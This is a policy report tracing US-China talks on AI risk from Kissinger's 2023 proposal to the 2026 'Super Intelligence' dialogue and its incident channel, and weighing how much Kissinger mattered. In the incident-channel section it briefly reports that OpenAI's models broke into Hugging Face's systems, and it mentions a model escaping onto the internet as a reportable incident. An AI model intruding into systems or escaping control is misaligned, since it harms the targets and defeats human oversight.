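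The lack of an advisory group probably mattered most. The Geneva delegations spoke for governments in a dispute over chips, and neither could set it aside for a day. Scientists with no power to change the export controls would have had less reason to argue about them. They might also have persuaded Chinese officials that losing control of an AI system was a practical concern. Unofficial groups of experts were already meeting, including one in Thailand the same week as the Geneva talks, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). But no president had appointed them, and neither government had to listen to their conclusions.

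## The lapse and revival of official talks under Trump, 2025 to 2026

During the transition after the 2024 election, Jake Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue that had begun in Geneva. The new administration did not, and the two governments held no more formal talks on AI risks until September 2026. By then a new American model had alarmed officials in Washington and, it seems, in Beijing.

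### Why the channel lapsed

The talks had already stalled when Trump took office in January 2025, because the second round that Sullivan and Wang Yi had agreed on never took place. In the May 2026 Los Angeles Times report *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, Sullivan called the Trump administration's view of AI "far more laissez-faire" than his own. He had helped start the talks and wanted them to continue, but other accounts agree with his. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* recalled Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials mocking AI safety and promising to focus on winning.

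Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers wanted to speed up because they saw a "winner-takes-all race". On that view, any limit helps the country that is behind. The argument is much weaker if the loser will have comparable models a few months later, because it could then do great harm with them or let someone else do so.

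The two governments still argued about AI in 2025, but mostly about chips and computing power, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, that October, and the AI talks did not resume.

Some prominent people in China wanted official talks to resume. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy, notes that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for new government talks at Davos in January 2026. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks in Munich the next month. Neither spoke for the government, which had been in no hurry to hold talks under Biden either. Still, the main obstacle in 2025 was probably in Washington.

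### What Mythos changed

In April 2026 Anthropic began briefing officials on Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Singer wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found flaws that experts had missed for decades. Such a model can help a program's owner repair it or help an attacker break in. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the heads of large American banks, was shaken by how vulnerable they were, and advised colleagues that the government should review future models before release. Technology companies objected, and the White House assured them that any review would be voluntary.

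American officials told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had alarmed both governments. The evidence that it alarmed Beijing is weaker. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official who had been at Geneva, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair". On 13 May, an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Beijing think tank, cited the model as an example of how fast AI was advancing. Sullivan thought the Chinese government's sense of urgency had grown. None of these is a statement by a serving Chinese official, but Beijing's quick agreement to new talks in May is consistent with alarm.

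The two governments probably had somewhat different fears, either of which was a reason to talk. Bessent worried that criminals or terrorists would get hold of such a model. Chinese leaders shared that worry, but they also faced a rival whose companies had built a powerful means of attack that China lacked. Kissinger and Allison had asked for action in 2023, before AI had caused a serious scare, and Mythos now caused one without a disaster.

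### Beijing, May 2026

Early in May the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official AI talks, with Bessent leading for the United States. On 7 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that no information was available, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* Three days later a senior American official told reporters that the two countries should set up a communication channel on AI, but that its form was undecided.

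Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed on a dialogue between their governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Guo said the two countries should promote the development of AI and improve its governance, but he did not name any specific danger.

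The White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then, so Geopolitechs reproduced what Trump and Bessent had said on television. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to put on guardrails "when we are competing with each other", but said he wanted some. Bessent was clearer, telling CNBC that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking" and would agree on a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from nonstate actors. He said China was substantially behind the United States but had a very advanced AI industry.

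Bessent said the talks could start within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) quoted a prediction that the first meeting would solve no major problem and might only settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Asia Times (2026) reported that many Chinese commentators were suspicious of Trump's motives. They thought he wanted talks because he feared that China, which had just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, was gaining the upper hand. China's foreign ministry was more welcoming, and its spokesman Lin Jian said on 24 July that China was willing to carry out what the two leaders had agreed, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026).

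### New York and Washington, September 2026

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the talks in New York on the weekend of 19 and 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House. The main American proposal was a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to an Associated Press report (Sedensky 2026, *Bessent*). Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Xinhua said only that the two men had discussed issues relating to AI.

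China's commerce ministry called this meeting the two countries' first dialogue on AI, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. It was the first under Trump, but the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva two years earlier. The meeting also covered tariffs and a new Board of Trade. Bessent and He Lifeng, both economic officials close to their presidents, had more authority than the Geneva delegates. But the arrangement tied AI to trade, so a quarrel over tariffs could also stop the AI talks.

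Trump's public statements that week did not match what his treasury secretary was doing. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit, 24 September, he posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He said this was China's position too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", referring to the Department of Justice.

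A few hours later, Xi instead said beside him that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". This committed Xi to very little, and Roytburg points out that such language let Beijing present itself as the responsible party.

The fullest early account of the private conversation came from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, whose *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) is quoted in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). In it, Xi proposed that the two sides continue their dialogue, exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and jointly prevent its misuse. Trump reportedly answered that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation on it. Earlier that month he had called fears of AI a hoax. He may have been more worried in private, he may have been polite to a guest,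 or Chinese officials may have embellished his remarks.

The White House published its own account of the results late on 25 September in a *Fact Sheet* (2026). According to its passage on AI, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", would hold the next exchange by November, and would set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Both governments now described the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, which suggests that their officials had agreed on the phrase. The American summary of the 2023 Woodside meeting had mentioned only risks and safety.

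The two leaders had not really agreed on a name for the technology. According to the White House, both would say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because Trump thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. But the Chinese summary of the talks used "AI", as did Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) a month later. The new name is also confusing, since specialists use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, while Trump uses it for the whole field.

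### The incident channel

The channel is the most concrete result of the 2026 talks. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone", but that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements in mid-November still did not cover who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

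The case for it is still good. Xiao of CISS warned in May that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. That summer OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a model did the same to a Chinese bank, Chinese officials would need to know quickly whether anyone in America had ordered it, and a call could help if they believed the caller.

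A government will be tempted not to call, because it would have to admit that an American or Chinese company had lost control of a system, and the details might reveal what the system can do. It may also not know about the incident until the other side complains. Even if it does call, the other side may not answer, as Lloyd Austin found after the balloon incident in 2023. The two governments could reduce these problems by agreeing beforehand on a short list of incidents to report, such as a model escaping onto the internet, and on the few facts to give about each.

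### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent set out the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' report of the speech, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), gives three aims for the dialogue. The two countries would exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command", and warn each other of serious incidents. Nonstate actors, his main subject in May, are not among the aims, although testing models before release is one way to keep dangerous models from such actors.

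Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific summit, their third meeting of the year. Trump said afterward that they agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in December in *The AI arms race has a new front*. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails" and adds that the United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the meeting. China's account repeated that AI should remain under human control. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the new dialogue, or whether the presidents' conversation was the exchange promised for November.

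The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Faisal's *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

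The understanding Bessent described would go well beyond the 2024 statement in Lima, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Lima both governments published the same sentence, but Voice of America reported that no written statement after these talks included the understanding. Bessent also described two different rules. Requiring human involvement in any military decision would bar a drone from choosing its own target, but requiring it only for major actions probably would not. He did not say what counts as involvement, and a soldier who approves a machine's recommendations all day without time to check them is in a sense involved.

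On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Until a Chinese official confirms the understanding, it is best treated as an American account of a conversation. The two presidents were due to meet again at a summit in the United States before the end of the year.

### What each side wants to talk about

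| Subject | United States | China | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonstate groups | Keep powerful models away from them | Jointly prevent misuse, while promoting open models | No published measure |
| AI incidents | Alerts when national security is at risk | Agreed to a channel, according to the White House | A channel without published rules |
| Military decisions | Humans always involved, according to Bessent | AI in general under human control | A spoken understanding |
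| Loss of control | Bessent wants human judgment in command; Trump dismisses the fear | Xi wants AI always under human control | General statements |
| Chips | Keep and tighten export controls | Loosen them | No agreement |
| Worldwide rules | Opposed | In favor | No agreement |

The two governments have partly exchanged positions on loss of control since Geneva, where the Americans raised the danger and the Chinese thought it academic. China has begun some of the technical work. The Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and according to Singer, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said its results were similar to his company's. This work is better evidence of a change than Xi's phrase about human control, which could refer to runaway machines, terrorists or simply state regulation.

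Each government's interest in nonproliferation conflicts with something else it wants. At a Shanghai conference in July, Xi presented China as the leading champion of open-source AI. But according to Quartz (2026), Chinese authorities were also discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models, while Washington was considering restrictions on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight ones. If both governments acted, fewer people would have access to powerful Chinese models, even without an agreement between the two countries. Such limits can also make it harder to defend against attacks. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that when OpenAI's models attacked his company, the safeguards on closed American models prevented his team from using them in its defense. The team used an open Chinese model instead.

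The disagreement over chips has hardly changed. According to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. Xi told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other’s strengths, not guard against each other". The dispute did not block the dialogue or the incident channel, probably because neither requires China to accept a limit on computing.

The disagreement over global rules could become more troublesome. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A month later, Wang Yi told American visitors that the two countries should "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards". The Trump administration therefore wants an arrangement limited to the two governments, while Beijing wants it to lead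 to global rules.

### Doubts, and the case for starting small

Several former American officials doubted that the talks would achieve much. Remler said that Washington needed "clear-eyed expectations anchored to our own national interests". The Los Angeles Times described a pattern that worries such skeptics, in which Beijing says it is behind, asks for allowances, and ends up with a deal that Washington later regrets. It cited China's entry into the World Trade Organization and its cybersecurity negotiations with the Obama administration. The warning is valid for any deal that includes chips, but it applies less to an alert channel, in which both sides have the same duties and neither gives up any technology.

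Jeffrey Prescott, who served under Obama and Biden, made the opposite complaint, that the governments had attempted too little. In a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, he wrote that Trump had given Xi a party when he could have dealt with AI safety. He thought the September summit might be remembered as "a fatal blunder".

Most advice from both countries was to start with a few narrow subjects. People in the AI industry recommended separate deals on particular risks, like the one on nuclear weapons. In July, Brookings published a proposal for a modest technical exchange that would pair senior officials with technical experts and leave out export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. Thorbecke argued in Jewish World Review in September that each side mainly needed to learn what the other feared and how it was responding.

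Chinese specialists also set conditions, which *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarizes. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted exchanges on incident reports and methods of testing models, but said China would not accept a risk assessment system that the United States alone had defined. Sun Chenghao of CISS wanted to build on Lima by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and by working out detailed rules. He considered a total ban on AI in nuclear command and control unrealistic, so he wanted the two countries to agree on which uses to forbid. Such an agreement would address the largest gap in the Lima statement.

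One weakness of Trump and Xi's narrow start, a two-country alert system, is that it does not forbid anything. It can help contain an accident, but the two governments could run it for years without discussing a limit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different order to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Countries would first agree on simple prohibitions, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify one another's promises, and then build a global alert system.

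### Set beside the 2023 proposal

The talks most clearly resemble Kissinger and Allison's proposal in the presidents' involvement. Trump and Xi discussed AI at all three of their 2026 meetings, and the officials who prepared those meetings could speak for them. The concern with nonstate actors is also similar. Kissinger and Allison wanted each president to explain how he kept his companies from exporting risks, and Bessent's protocol would have been an answer. The incident channel, which is not in their article, is closer to Kissinger's May 2023 suggestion that each president appoint advisers who could reach the other side quickly, although neither government has named such advisers.

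The two governments have not carried out the later stages of the 2023 plan. They have published no new limit on any use of AI, and their dialogue has no joint group of scientists to prepare the next round. The Trump administration opposes anything like an international agency. It also relied on voluntary cooperation from American companies when the talks began, whereas Kissinger and Allison wanted mandatory safeguards.

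Guo did not mention Kissinger in announcing the dialogue, nor did the White House in its lines establishing it or Bessent in explaining it on CNBC. All three statements are short, and the people involved may have cited him elsewhere. Bessent gave his November speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, to which Kissinger had given his last public speech three years earlier.

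## What part Kissinger's efforts played

Kissinger wanted Washington and Beijing to talk about AI, and in November 2023 they agreed to. He may have helped by persuading leaders in person, by prompting unofficial talks that prepared the official ones, or by winning over officials who read his work. Others wanted the same result, and some started before he did. The case for his influence is stronger if he acted before the governments decided, if someone who took part says he mattered, and if the governments did something that he in particular had proposed, but weaker if they would probably have talked without him. His influence may have differed across the Woodside agreement of 2023, the Lima statement of 2024 and the revival of 2026.

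### Persuading the leaders

Wang Jisi, the scholar who visited Kissinger in New York in October 2023, makes the clearest claim that Kissinger's efforts contributed to official AI talks. In the obituary that Peking University republished, Wang notes that the US and Chinese presidents agreed to the talks about a month after that visit. He adds that this progress "should have included the hard work" of American experts, and names Kissinger and Allison.

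This is an inference, as the words "should have" suggest. Wang does not say that he helped prepare the summit, and he cites no official who did. Kissinger had told him the article was meant as advice for the summit, so he is a good witness to what Kissinger and Allison intended. But he does not claim to know whether Biden's or Xi's advisers acted on it, and he was writing a tribute to a man he admired.

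Jake Sullivan, who negotiated with Wang Yi for the United States, is a better-placed witness, and he does not name Kissinger in either of two accounts. In his January 2026 essay, he calls unofficial talks valuable but says that nothing can replace direct contact between governments. In his remarks quoted in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, he describes the Lima statement as "a breaking of the seal". Both accounts are short, and former officials tend to dwell on their own work, so the omission proves little. Still, Sullivan now holds a professorship named after Kissinger at the Harvard school where Allison teaches, and could easily have found an occasion to thank Kissinger.

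Other members of the Biden administration have not clarified what part Kissinger's efforts played. Rush Doshi led the negotiations on AI, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*. The article cites him on why the negotiations produced so little, but not on how they began. After Kissinger's death, Antony Blinken said that Kissinger had advised him as recently as about a month earlier. That would have been shortly before the Woodside summit, but Blinken did not say that they had discussed AI.

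The timing of Kissinger's July visit fits a role in starting the official preparations better than the timing of his article does. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) describes months of preparation by both sides before the commitment at Woodside. If that is right, officials were probably already at work when the article appeared on 13 October, 33 days before the summit. The article could have encouraged the officials but is unlikely to have prompted them to begin.

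Kissinger went to Beijing early enough to influence events, but by then the US government did not need persuading. American diplomats had proposed norms for military AI in The Hague that February, and Sullivan had spoken in June about keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons.

Kissinger is more likely to have influenced the Chinese side than the American one. Wang Yi discussed AI with him on 19 July. Wang later met Sullivan in Malta in September and in Washington in October, and the two worked out the proposal for official talks. Chinese officials tended to be suspicious of American proposals of this kind, so Wang may have found the idea easier to accept after hearing it from Kissinger, whom Beijing regarded as an old friend. This is the best circumstantial case for Kissinger's influence, but nobody has published what he and Wang said in July, and no participant has said that the conversation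 changed Wang's mind.

The governments' later actions are weak evidence of Kissinger's influence, because they followed the least distinctive part of his advice. Many people wanted the two presidents to discuss AI. Kissinger and Allison made a more unusual suggestion, a joint advisory group of scientists, but the presidents did not create one. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that the delegations in Geneva exchanged views on the risks of AI and on measures to govern it. Two of the three questions in Kissinger and Allison's article concern similar topics, but almost any first meeting on AI would have started with them. The delegations also discussed how AI could promote social and economic development, which was not among the article's questions.

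### The Mundie–Summers dialogue

Kissinger had offered to coordinate the American side of unofficial talks on AI. Within a year, on 7 August 2024, Craig Mundie, one of his closest collaborators and a co-author of his last book, *Genesis*, led the American delegation at a video meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue. His co-chair was Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary who was then on OpenAI's board. CPIFA's *The Second Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2024) describes the other Americans only as a rotating group with experience in government and business.

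CPIFA is the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, a state-backed body that deals with foreign politicians and scholars. Its president, Wang Chao, a former vice foreign minister, chaired the Chinese delegation. The delegation included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to the United States.

The two sides met again by video on 28 February 2025. CPIFA's *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2025) lists more of the Chinese members, including a senior vice president of the technology company Baidu, an AI ethics specialist from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a former deputy secretary-general of the State Council, China's cabinet. Xue Lan, who had asked Kissinger about AI in New York in October 2023, also took part. The topic was "Current Risks in AI Governance and Proposed Recommendations", but the notice lists no recommendations. It records only that both sides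 thought AI governance deserved serious study and were willing to keep talking.

There is no known public record of the first meeting. The second and third were nearly seven months apart. If the first and second were equally far apart, the first would have been in January 2024, after Woodside. Two meetings are too few to establish a schedule, so this is only a guess.

There is also no direct evidence that Kissinger started the series. The connection is plausible because of his offer, his work with Mundie and his standing with the Chinese foreign policy officials from whom CPIFA draws its leaders. But neither notice mentions him. Chinese institutions have usually been glad to advertise their links with Kissinger (CISS, for example, held a memorial dinner for him and published the speeches), so CPIFA would have had good reason to mention him if it had regarded the dialogue as his legacy. Mundie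 also had his own reputation in technology and did not need Kissinger's introduction to interest Chinese AI experts.

Even if Kissinger inspired the series, it probably began too late to affect Woodside, though it could have affected later decisions. The August 2024 meeting took place three weeks before Sullivan and Wang Yi agreed to hold a second round of official talks. However, no official has linked the meeting to that agreement, and the second round never took place under Biden.

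Mundie was still talking to Chinese experts in 2026, when the two governments considered resuming official talks. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders’ summit*, which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report from that May, describes his discussions with people from Tsinghua University and large Chinese AI companies about the safety of frontier models, technical safeguards and strategic stability. The summary does not specify whether these discussions were part of the CPIFA series or whether Summers was involved. Summers may no longer be a co-chair, since he announced in November 2025 that he was stepping back from public commitments.

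Allison also met Chinese leaders after Kissinger's death. Madduri, Nakoulima and Yu report in *Former HKS Dean Graham Allison Met With Chinese President Xi Jinping* that he met Wang Yi alone on 26 March 2024 and joined a group of American executives who met Xi the next day. Allison said he went in his "personal capacity". According to his assistant, he met Wang mainly to discuss how to escape "Thucydides's Trap", Allison's term for the danger of war when a rising power threatens a ruling one.

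Biden and Xi discussed the AI talks, among other subjects, by telephone on 2 April. Allison said he had nothing to do with the call. He may well have raised AI in Beijing, since he had written about it with Kissinger five months earlier. But the presidents had agreed to the Geneva talks by then, so at most he could have encouraged Wang and Xi to go ahead with them.

### Who took up the public argument

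Kissinger's admirers mostly claim that he tried to bring about talks, and say little about whether he succeeded. In *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*, a review of *Genesis*, Reiss (2025) writes that Kissinger devoted his final years to bringing the two countries together on AI. Reiss also calls the governments' 2024 meetings on AI unproductive and the results "miles short" of what the danger requires. The Nixon Foundation credits Kissinger with diplomatic efforts, at the age of 100, to start talks on limiting AI arms.

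The foundation also quotes a colleague who said that before Kissinger took up AI, "none of us were talking about" its effect on governance and society. That may be true of the technology executives Kissinger knew, but other Americans were already discussing military AI with Chinese experts around the time he published his first essay on AI in 2018.

Allison and Schmidt were better placed than almost anyone to credit Kissinger with bringing about the official talks. They discussed him at Harvard on 2 December 2025. *Kissinger and the Future of AI*, a summary of the event, records their stories about his life and his comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, but no claim that he was responsible for the talks. They may have said more than the summary includes.

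Officials in Washington showed little sign of adopting the article's argument. In Lima, Sullivan told reporters that the nuclear statement was not arms control. In his 2026 essay, he grants that the comparison with nuclear arms control has "some merit", but attributes the comparison to "many commentators". He does call the United States and China "the two AI superpowers", as Scott Bessent did on television that May. The article rests on the same idea, but the phrase had been common for years before Kissinger and Allison wrote.

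In China, Wang Jisi drew attention to the article in his obituary of Kissinger, but the label "arms control" may have made the proposal less attractive there. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, cites a 2026 commentary in Chinese state media that accused Washington of mixing up AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Kimmel also recalls that earlier talks turned into exchanges of grievances or broke down over unrelated disputes. A Chinese official who shared the commentator's suspicion would have found it easier to defend a "dialogue" than a plan to limit China's weapons.

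Kissinger's associates kept his cause in public view. *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, a New York Times column by Thomas Friedman, relied heavily on Mundie's thinking, as Friedman acknowledged. He told hawks in both countries that they were "delusional" if they thought the two AI superpowers could safely treat each other as enemies. Part of his case was commercial, because the two countries would need to trust each other to trade goods that contain AI, whereas Kissinger and Allison had based their case on the danger of catastrophe. The column brought the general cause to a large readership, but it is not evidence that the 2023 proposal itself was gaining support.

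### Unofficial talks that began earlier

In December 2021, Kissinger complained at the Council on Foreign Relations that the United States was not discussing restraints on AI with China. This was true of the two governments, but American and Chinese experts had been holding such discussions for at least two years.

The best documented series brings together CISS and the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute. It began in 2019 with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, and the participants meet in neutral countries. By the time Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* appeared in spring 2024, they had met nine times. They had agreed that weapons that use AI should obey the laws of war and operate under appropriate human oversight. They had also started a glossary, because the two sides used the same terms differently. For its first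 six entries, including "autonomous weapons systems", they compared the definitions in each government's documents rather than trying to write common ones.

The group had also reached an understanding that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi said nearly the same thing in Lima that November. Kissinger and Allison had not proposed such a pledge. The participants had worked quietly, partly to help the governments gain the confidence to deal with each other directly.

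Some of the people involved say their work made a difference. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, has taken part in unofficial talks on military AI since about 2020. In NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), he says the nuclear agreement "was only possible by years of quiet dialogue" on the subject.

"Only possible" overstates the experts' role. The American government had adopted a broader version of the principle in 2022, so it did not need Chinese experts to suggest it. After five years of unofficial discussion, China still did not endorse the principle in Seoul, two months before Lima. The experts could more plausibly have helped on the Chinese side, by giving officials in Beijing time to examine the idea and establish that it was harmless.

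A former senior American official similarly told DefenseScoop that, without unofficial talks, AI probably would not have been among the Woodside summit's seven planned results. The official had taken part in a series of such talks that took up AI around 2018. The subject was so complicated, the official said, that somebody had to make officials on both sides comfortable enough to recommend it to their leaders. Former officials did this partly by telling old colleagues, "over a beer", what they had heard.

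Like Wang Jisi's obituary, the official's claim is an inference by someone with a stake in the answer, and the official spoke anonymously. It is somewhat better evidence because the official was describing a process from the inside. The American participants met Pentagon officials before their May 2024 session in Thailand and planned to meet them again afterward.

The group's work was also much more detailed than Kissinger and Allison's article. In one exercise, a software fault caused one imaginary country's weapon to kill another's pilot. The participants realized that nobody would believe the death was an accident. They then drafted standards for testing such weapons and investigating accidents. The two governments set up a channel for a related problem in 2026, although no official has traced it to these exercises.

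The Biden administration sometimes deliberately used unofficial talks to test ideas before formal negotiations. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on the National Security Council, told NPR that it did this when trying to restore the military contacts China had cut off in 2022. Americans floated ideas in unofficial meetings about who should talk and on what subjects, and the administration then took those ideas into formal negotiations. Biden and Xi restored the contacts at Woodside. Beran was not describing the AI talks, but her example shows that the administration could test Chinese opinion without Kissinger.

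Kissinger had better access to Chinese leaders than the older groups did. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in the Tsinghua talks, says that an unofficial dialogue can never claim more access than official diplomats have. Kissinger did have more in July 2023, when he met China's defense minister, who was refusing to see his American counterpart, and could put an idea directly to Xi. Edelman and his colleagues instead offered time, since serving officials cannot spend a hundred hours discussing one problem or write long studies of it. Officials can also completely disown any of the experts' suggestions they dislike.

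The official talks in 2024 went badly, even though the experts had been meeting for five years, partly to ease the way for such talks. Ryan Hass, who leads the Brookings side of the experts' conversation, calls the meeting "shambolic" and says the two governments arrived with different expectations because diplomats had not prepared it. The experts may have helped the governments decide to meet, but they had much less influence over what the delegations said there.

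More unofficial talks followed. In April 2025, Da Wei of CISS and Rick Waters of the Carnegie Endowment chaired a discussion of AI competition and the spread of AI to developing countries, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS and Carnegie Endowment for International Peace Co-host* (2025). The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) records that experts discussed semiconductors and other subjects that October, at the eighth round of another series. So many people carried similar messages between the two capitals that the effect of any one of them is hard to isolate.

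### Whether the governments would have talked anyway

| Possible influence | Early enough? | Who says it mattered? | Match with what the governments did | Talks likely without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissinger's July 2023 meetings | Yes, for Woodside | Wang Jisi credits Kissinger in general, by inference | Talks, but no advisory group | Yes |
| The October 2023 article | Probably too late to start the preparations for Woodside | Wang Jisi, by inference | Presidents discussed AI, but no advisory group | Yes |
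| Mundie–Summers dialogue | Probably not for Woodside; yes for later decisions | Nobody, as far as is known | General subjects only | Yes |
| Allison's March 2024 meetings | Not for Woodside | Nobody; he denied any part in the April call | None known | Yes |
| Brookings–Tsinghua and other early talks | Yes | Participants, for Woodside and Lima | Close to the Lima statement | Yes, though perhaps not the Lima statement |

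In November 2023 the two governments had many reasons to discuss AI, and it would have been surprising if they had not. ChatGPT had been public for a year. Xi had announced a Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October, five days after the *Foreign Affairs* article, and his officials must have started preparing it before the article appeared. Biden signed a long executive order on AI on 30 October, and both countries sent delegations to Britain's AI safety summit two days later. The presidents also wanted something to show for their meeting after a very bad year for relations, and an agreement to hold talks required neither to give anything up.

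Kissinger could still have affected when the talks began or how readily Beijing agreed to them. An agreement was likely even without him, but it might have come six months later, or Xi might have insisted on discussing chips first. There is too little evidence to confirm or rule out an influence of that size.

The events of 2025 suggest that private persuasion and unofficial talks were not enough by themselves. Official contact on AI risks lapsed under Trump, but the experts kept meeting. The Mundie–Summers group met in February 2025, a month after Trump took office. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025) reports that the Brookings–Tsinghua series held its thirteenth round in Dubai in November, with more than 30 participants. Participants rehearsed crises involving nonstate groups and AI systems that behaved inconsistently,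 and discussed how to build on the Lima statement. These meetings did not lead either government to reopen official talks.

Anthropic's Mythos model explains the timing of the renewed US–China talks much better than Kissinger's 2023 article does. Trump and Xi agreed to resume official talks in May 2026, a month after Anthropic revealed what Mythos could do. Concern rose in both countries after Anthropic's announcement, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Singer said at the time that Chinese models would probably soon have similar abilities, and that people could misuse a model from either country to cause harm anywhere.

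But the unofficial talks may have made restarting easier. In late April 2026, three American researchers spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing arguing that people could lose control of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* reports that they found a basis for a structured dialogue. By then, Americans and Chinese had seven years of notes on which subjects they could usefully discuss.

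Some of the arguments for the revived talks resemble Kissinger's but may not have come from him. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in San Francisco that dialogue was "how we get visibility into where China is going". Kissinger had said in May 2023 that he valued negotiations partly for what each side learned about the other, but Chu could have reached this view from her own years in Beijing. She also hoped that talks would help the United States find and exploit China's weaknesses, a hope Kissinger had not expressed in that interview.
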